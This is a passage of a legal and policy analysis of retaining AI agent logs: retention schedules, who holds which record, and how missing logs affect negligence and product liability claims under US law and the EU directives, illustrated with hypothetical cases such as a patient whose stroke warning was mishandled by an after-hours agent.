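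Incident reports can also leak confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident on purpose, hoping to learn secrets from the victim's compulsory report. They recommend replacing free text with broad categories and setting different levels of detail for the public, for people trying to reproduce an incident, and for courts. Publishing only totals still carries some risk, because an attacker who files carefully chosen false reports may be able to work out a competitor's real one from the published figures.

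### Investigations led by lawyers

Companies may fear that thorough records will give their opponents the evidence for a case against them. In the United States, privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers who are giving legal advice, and a related rule protects material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court said that privilege covers the communications but not the underlying facts. Neither rule would ordinarily protect an agent's log, which software writes automatically before any dispute.

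An engineer's report on the accident is a harder case. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The tubing vendor could reduce the risk of a similar order by keeping two files. The first would hold the original log, the settings and a plain account of the repairs, which the vendor should expect to disclose. The second would hold its lawyers' assessment of who was at fault. A retention rule needs to cover only the first file.

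This does not remove the incentive to investigate less. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU aviation law, which makes reporting compulsory, protects the people who report from punishment, and removes identifying details. Such rules could encourage engineers to admit mistakes while still letting claimants obtain the log.

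### Small operators

If the coding agent at the dentists' booking company did 50 runs a day at a million tokens each, six months of text would fill 36.5 gigabytes and cost 84 cents a month to store. Deciding what to log, configuring the logging and writing the documentation might still burden the company's two engineers. Answering a lawyer's request could cost far more. The estimate for reviewing The New York Times's small spreadsheet of AI logs was $1 million.

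The vendor should do most of the work because it can build logging into the scaffold once for all its customers. It would turn logging on by default and provide a button that exports a run's logs and prevents their deletion. The operator would still have to save its own instructions and press the button. An operator that writes its own scaffold would also have to do the vendor's share, though it could use existing logging software.

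Risk tiers would also spare small companies unnecessary work. An agent that only drafts text for a person to check needs less logging than one that can spend money, delete data or reject an applicant. The agent's powers are a better guide to its tier than the size of the business, since the dentists' agent could delete the appointments database. Tiers based on powers would cover the tubing agent, which the EU's list of high-risk uses leaves out.

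### A retention schedule

The schedule below combines these proposals, though no single source proposes all of it. The 30-day period follows common practice among developers, and the six-month period follows the EU minimum. "Incident" means a significant loss, a complaint that describes one, or a discovery that the agent seriously exceeded its authority. The first company to learn of an incident would have to notify the others promptly, because otherwise the vendor and the developer will keep deleting records.

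| Record | Holder | Ordinary period | What an incident changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete inputs and outputs, including tool calls and replies | The vendor, with a copy that the operator can export | 30 days if the agent only drafts text; six months if it can act; longer if irreversible harm could take longer to surface | Keep the run and related runs until the investigation and any lawsuit end |
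| Raw chain of thought | The developer; or the customer in encrypted form, while the developer keeps the key | Same as the inputs and outputs | Keep the text and the key; give investigators restricted access |
| Instructions, permissions, model version, settings and random seed | The operator, vendor and developer, each for its own part | While in use, then as long as any log that depends on them | Copy them before anyone makes a repair |
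| Change logs for the model and scaffold | The developer and the vendor | Same as the settings | Stop deletion and record every repair |
| Approvals, and automatic checks that the agent passed | Whoever runs the check | Same as the inputs and outputs | Keep them with the run |
| Memory entries and their origins | Whoever hosts the agent's memory | While the agent can use the entry, then six months | Copy the whole memory before correcting it |
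| Changes the agent made in databases and other tools | The operator or the tool's provider | Six months | Copy the tool's current state before restoring it, if that is safe |
| One copy of each model version | The developer | As long as anyone must keep logs from that version | Keep the software needed to run it as well |
| Activations | Nobody | None | The developer recomputes them if investigators need them |
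| The log's final hash | Someone outside the vendor's control | As long as the log | Compare it with the log that the vendor produces |

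## Whether better records would make liability claims workable

A retention schedule helps an injured person only if the saved records change the outcome of a claim. According to the argument that they do, companies take more care when they expect to pay for the harm their agents cause, and they expect to pay only if injured people can prove what happened. If that is right, missing logs make harm harder to prevent as well as to compensate.

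### What an injured patient has to prove

In a hypothetical case, a medical practice in California rents an AI agent to answer patients' messages after hours. The agent can book appointments and tell people to call an ambulance. One evening, a 52-year-old bus driver describes her symptoms, and the agent books her a routine appointment for the following Tuesday. She has a stroke overnight and will never drive again. Her lost earnings and care come to $1 million. She remembers nothing of that evening, the chat window did not save the conversation, and the practice says she mentioned only a headache.

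To win a negligence claim against the practice, the patient must prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and how much she lost. She can prove the duty and the loss without a log, but whether the practice breached its duty depends on what she typed. A careful service would have told a patient with a numb arm to call an ambulance, but a routine appointment might be a reasonable response to a headache.

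She would also need the message to prove causation. Even if the practice had carelessly switched off a filter for emergency symptoms, she would have to show that the filter would have caught her message, which nobody can test without the text. A neurologist can say whether treatment that evening would have prevented the disability, but this helps her only if she can first prove that the practice's carelessness delayed the treatment.

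A product claim against the agent's vendor is similarly difficult, because without a log she may not know which defect to allege. The scaffold was probably defective if it cut long messages short and dropped her sentence about a numb arm, but the fault lies elsewhere if the model received the whole message and misjudged it.

### Why an operator might prefer to keep no logs

Suppose the patient has a 60% chance of proving her claim with a log and a 20% chance without one. On a $1 million claim, the practice's expected liability is $600,000 with a log and $200,000 without, so keeping no logs saves the practice $400,000 per incident. The saving could be larger. If a trial costs the claimant's side $250,000, which is more than the $200,000 she can expect to recover without a log, she may never sue.

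A practice that expects to pay $200,000 for such an incident also has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing it, even though the patient loses $1 million.

Careless operators gain the most from missing logs. If courts cannot tell careful operators from careless ones without logs, both might lose 20% of claims. An operator whose agent is at fault in only 10% of incidents would then expect to pay $200,000 on $1 million in claims without logs and $100,000 with them, so it would want to keep logs.

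A law could reverse the incentive by requiring courts to presume that a missing log would have supported the claimant. Suppose this raises the patient's chance of winning without a log to 80%.

| What the operator did | Successful claims out of 100 | Expected liability per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Kept logs | 60 | $600,000 |
| Kept no logs, and the law has no presumption | 20 | $200,000 |
| Kept no logs, and the law has a presumption | 80 | $800,000 |

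An operator now saves $200,000 per incident by not having logs. A presumption against operators without logs would remove that advantage only if it raised the claimant's chance of winning above 60%. At 50%, an operator without logs would still save $100,000. A regulator could instead fine companies for missing records without proof of harm, as securities regulators do, but the patient would not receive the fine.

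Honest operators also lose logs, for instance when a disk fails. If this happened in 2% of incidents, the presumption would raise their average expected liability only from $592,000 to $604,000. Individual operators could still suffer badly. If logs disappeared by accident in 100 incidents, operators were at fault for 60 of the incidents, and 80 claims succeeded, at least 20 of the 40 blameless operators would have to pay $1 million each.

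Without the presumption, only 20 of those claims would succeed, and at least 40 people with good claims would get nothing. On these numbers, the presumption reduces the minimum number of wrong results from 40 to 20. It also moves the cost of the remaining errors to companies that could have kept a second copy. A legislature could exempt an operator that had tested its backups and lost the log for reasons outside its control. A general excuse for accidents would be too generous, because any operator with a missing log could claim an accident.

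### Logging by design

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent body that the European Commission had set up, proposed "logging by design". Producers would have to build logging into a technology if the information was typically essential for establishing whether one of its risks had materialised. The duty would apply only where logging was proportionate, given its cost, the size of the risk and the effect on other people's rights.

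The experts would require logs from self-driving cars, because traffic accidents are frequent and severe and logging would add little to the price of an expensive vehicle. They would not require logs from a child's AI-equipped doll, because recording the child's conversations would do more harm than good.

If a company failed to log data or give the victim access to it, the court would presume that the missing data would have proved the point in dispute, though the company could try to rebut this. In the group's example, two self-driving cars normally exchange signals about which should enter a lane first. They crash, and one owner is hurt. The other owner refuses to disclose her car's data, so the court presumes that her car signalled the other to go first and then went first itself. The presumption covers only what the data would have shown, so the stroke patient would still need a neurologist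 to prove that earlier treatment would have helped.

If the second car had never recorded the signals, its owner would still have to compensate the injured person but could recover the money from the car's producer. The medical practice could likewise recover its money from a vendor whose scaffold had no logging, so the cost would fall on the company best able to add logging.

Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group’s Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticise the Expert Group for relying mainly on rules of evidence instead of substantive liability rules. They have a point, because a presumption that decides who wins when nobody knows what happened still leaves open how careful the operator should have been.

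### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have given courts useful powers over evidence, but only for high-risk systems. An injured person with a plausible claim could have asked a court to order disclosure even before suing, if the company had already refused a request. After suing, the person could also have asked for an order to preserve evidence. These orders could have applied to companies outside the lawsuit, such as the model's developer, once the claimant had made proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant.

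A defendant that disobeyed such an order would have faced a rebuttable presumption that it had breached its duty of care. But the orders covered only evidence "at its disposal", so they could not have produced a log that did not exist. The proposal also included a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system could use this presumption by proving one of several listed breaches of the AI Act, such as poor training data or inadequate human oversight. The list did not include a failure to keep logs. The proposal was therefore weaker than the 2019 version against a vendor that had recorded nothing.

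The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October 2026, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said several members saw gaps in the law after the year's agent incidents. The critics are right about logs, because the AI Act's logging rules will cover only listed uses and do not specify what a court should presume when a log is missing.

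### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

If the stroke had happened in Munich in 2027, the patient could sue the vendor as the agent's manufacturer. She could also sue the model's developer if a defect in that component made the agent defective. The directive would not make the medical practice liable merely for using the agent, although ordinary negligence law might. The directive would treat the practice as a manufacturer if the practice had built the agent or put its own name on it.

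Under Article 9, the vendor must disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can protect trade secrets and require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable way. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) point out that the vendor may therefore have to compile or classify evidence as well as hand over existing documents. That would help a claimant who receives an agent's log full of unexplained fields.

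Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the vendor fails to disclose the evidence. It also presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. The vendor can rebut both presumptions.

The presumption for failing to disclose probably does not apply to a log that never existed, because the vendor never had it at its disposal. The patient would have to use another part of Article 10, which requires a court to presume a defect, causation or both if two conditions hold. She must face "excessive difficulties" in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity, and she must show that what she alleges is likely. A missing log might satisfy the first condition. To meet the second, she could have an expert send the same agent 200 messages that mention a numb arm and count how often it books a routine appointment.

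The court also presumes a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. From December 2027, if the AI Act's logging rules cover her agent, she could argue that failing to log is such a breach. The vendor would reply that logs help people investigate injuries but do not prevent them. This is only partly right, since the Act also requires logs for monitoring risks.

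A vendor could also lawfully delete the log long before the patient's time to sue ran out. She has three years from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months.

The directive protects only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for work, so the copper tubing manufacturer and the salmon wholesaler could not claim under it. It also generally does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection for physical harm with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear the losses from the bank's AI agent.

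### Progress before the December deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. By September, Lanphear and colleagues counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, and five with no known public progress.

Germany's parliament scheduled its vote on a new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). It passed the law that month, with effect from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Sweden will probably be late, because the bill a parliamentary committee backed in November would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). As of 4 December, Austria's government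 had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

National versions of the directive may differ in how easily a claimant can rely on missing evidence. The Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive" from the difficulty test, which arguably makes the presumption easier to obtain. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defence lawyers, question whether the directive allows this. A Brussels business group has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*.

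The table compares what happens to a company whose log is missing, on the assumption that the 2019 proposal would have required logging for the product.

| Rule | The company has the log but withholds it | The company lost the log | Nobody made the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's proposal, 2019 | Court presumes the disputed point | Same | Same |
| AI Liability Directive, withdrawn | Court presumes a breach of duty if the company disobeys an order | Same, if the company disobeyed an order to preserve it | No presumption for that reason alone |
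| Product Liability Directive | Court presumes a defect | Unclear | Probably no presumption for that reason alone |
| US federal courts | Judge can punish disobedience of a discovery order | Adverse inference only if the company meant to deprive its opponent | No general presumption |

### Suing over the lost evidence itself

American claimants have sometimes sought damages for the loss of evidence itself, as a separate wrong known as the tort of spoliation. A California appeals court recognised such a claim in 1984, but the state's highest court rejected it for most cases in 1998, in a dispute much like the stroke patient's.

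Kristopher Bowyer, a child injured by a lack of oxygen at birth, sued the hospital for malpractice. The hospital could not find the monitor strips that recorded his heartbeat during labour. Like an agent's transcript, the strips were an automatic record of events that the claimant could not describe. Bowyer alleged that the hospital had destroyed them on purpose, and asked for separate damages.

In *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court (Bowyer)*, Kennard (1998), writing for the court, condemned the deliberate destruction of evidence but refused to allow a separate claim for it against a party to the original lawsuit if the claimant knew or should have known of the loss before that case was decided. Kennard thought the existing penalties were strong enough. Jurors would also have to guess what the lost record contained and whether it would have changed the result. A separate trial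 would mean hearing the whole malpractice case again, and fear of such claims could lead companies to keep useless material indefinitely.

In *Temple Community Hospital v. Superior Court (Ramos)* (George, 1999), the California Supreme Court also refused to allow claims against outsiders who deliberately destroy evidence (The Recorder, 1999). In *Farmers Ins. Exchange v. Superior Court (Han)* (Richli, 2000), a California appeals court rejected claims for carelessly losing evidence. Ohio has allowed claims for wilful destruction since 1993, but Reed Smith (1999) found that only a few jurisdictions had adopted any version of the tort.

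Some of Kennard's reasoning is less convincing for AI agents. The existing penalties mostly apply to parties to a lawsuit, but the only copy of a transcript may belong to a developer that nobody has sued. Kennard also inferred from the small number of reported cases that the penalties deter people from destroying records. But undiscovered destruction produces no reported cases, and a claimant who has never seen a log may not know it existed.

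The objection about guesswork is stronger, and it favours a presumption in the original lawsuit, where one jury can decide everything. Kennard cites a 1722 English case in which a jeweller failed to produce a jewel that a chimney sweep had given him to value. The court told the jury to assume that the jewel was of the finest quality unless the jeweller produced it. A separate tort would also not cover logs that nobody made, because nobody has destroyed anything. An operator can protect itself better with a contract that requires the developer to keep transcripts, and can sue for breach if the developer does not keep them.

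Without a log, an American claimant can sometimes ask a jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies describes the English case behind this doctrine, in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a pedestrian in 1863. Such accidents rarely happen unless somebody has been careless. The doctrine would help someone hit by a delivery robot more than it would help the stroke patient, because people can have strokes even after reasonable advice.

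### What a complete log would leave undecided

Suppose the patient gets the log, and it shows that she reported a numb arm. Critics of a records-based approach can still object that the log proves what the agent did, but not what standard it had to meet. The practice might argue that it chose a reputable product and followed the instructions.

The 2019 expert group proposed treating an agent used in place of a human helper much as the law treats the helper. An operator that would be liable for an employee's mistake would be liable for the agent's, even if it had chosen and supervised the agent carefully. In one of the group's examples, a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made, so a court can easily find that it performed badly. Once machines outperform people, courts would compare the agent with other machines on the market. The experts did not reach a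 final conclusion on the benchmark for judging performance, but comparison with a human would suit the stroke case. A court could ask whether a competent nurse reading the same message would have called an ambulance. It would not have to identify the exact step where the agent went wrong, which experts reading the logs often disagree about.

A log may also show that a combination of products caused the harm without showing whose part failed. The group would hold all the companies liable for the full amount if their parts belong to one commercial and technical unit and the victim can prove that at least one part caused the harm. The patient could then collect the $1 million from either the vendor or the developer, and the two companies would divide the cost between themselves. Each would have a strong reason to keep a log showing that its own part had worked. The Product Liability Directive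 also allows joint liability, but only among companies that are each liable for the damage.

Where one company is responsible for several possible causes, the group would add their probabilities. Suppose a retailer's delivery robot hits a pedestrian. There is a 40% chance that the cause was an update the retailer missed, a 25% chance that it was an employee overloading the robot, and a 35% chance that it was interference by outsiders. Neither of the first two causes is more likely than not, but the retailer is responsible for both and together they come to 65%, so a court could require the retailer to prove that neither caused the accident.

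### Empty pockets and private hearings

Good records cannot make an insolvent defendant pay. If the medical practice had $100,000 and no insurance, the patient could recover at most a tenth of her loss from it. The practice's incentives would also be weaker, because its expected payment would be $60,000 with a log and $20,000 without one. Joint liability helps if the vendor or developer has more money. The directive also lets member states use compensation schemes when the liable companies are insolvent.

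Another objection is that many disputes never reach a public court. If the patient accepted an arbitration clause when she signed up, a private arbitrator may decide her claim. Arbitrators can order the practice to produce its log, but they generally have less power than courts to obtain documents from outsiders such as the developer. A confidential settlement would keep the log private. Good records can still help her win her claim or negotiate a better settlement.

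Other patients lose out because they may never learn that the scaffold cuts long messages short. Legislators could deal with this by requiring operators to report serious incidents to a regulator, whatever happens to the claim. Arbitration is less of an obstacle for injured strangers, such as the pedestrian hit by the robot, because they usually haven't agreed to an arbitration clause.

### Strict liability and insurance

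A more radical objection is that the law could avoid many disputes about evidence by making operators liable regardless of fault. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended this for technologies that people operate in non-private environments and that can typically cause significant harm. If one company chose to use the system and another continuously defined its features and supported it, the company with more control over the risk would be liable.

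Strict liability would make claims over physical accidents much easier to prove. A pedestrian injured by a retailer's robot would have to prove only that the robot caused the injury, not that anyone had been careless. It would help a stroke patient less if she blamed an agent's response for a delay in treatment. She would still have to show that the response caused the delay, and that depends on what she typed. Engineers would also need the logs to prevent a repeat, and the companies would need them to divide the cost.

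Compulsory insurance would solve the problem of defendants who cannot pay, and the expert group thought it more suitable as harm became more frequent or severe. But insurance alone would not make operators keep logs. In the example, the insurer would save $400,000 when the log was missing, which would give it a financial reason to tolerate poor records. It might still want logs to set premiums or to recover money from a vendor. With the presumption, a missing log would cost the insurer $200,000, and it could charge operators more if they kept no logs.

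Insurers anticipate multi-million-dollar claims if people sue AI developers over wrongdoing by their systems, as Prickett (2026) reports in *‘Rogue’ AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers*. They do not seem to have agreed on which logs operators must keep, but they could make logging a condition of cover, as cyber insurers commonly do with security measures such as multi-factor authentication.

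If the practice broke such a condition, the insurer might refuse to pay and leave the patient with an uninsured defendant. Compulsory motor insurance has a similar problem when a driver breaks the terms of the policy. Many countries require the insurer to pay the victim anyway and let it recover the money from the driver afterwards. A law on AI agents could do the same.
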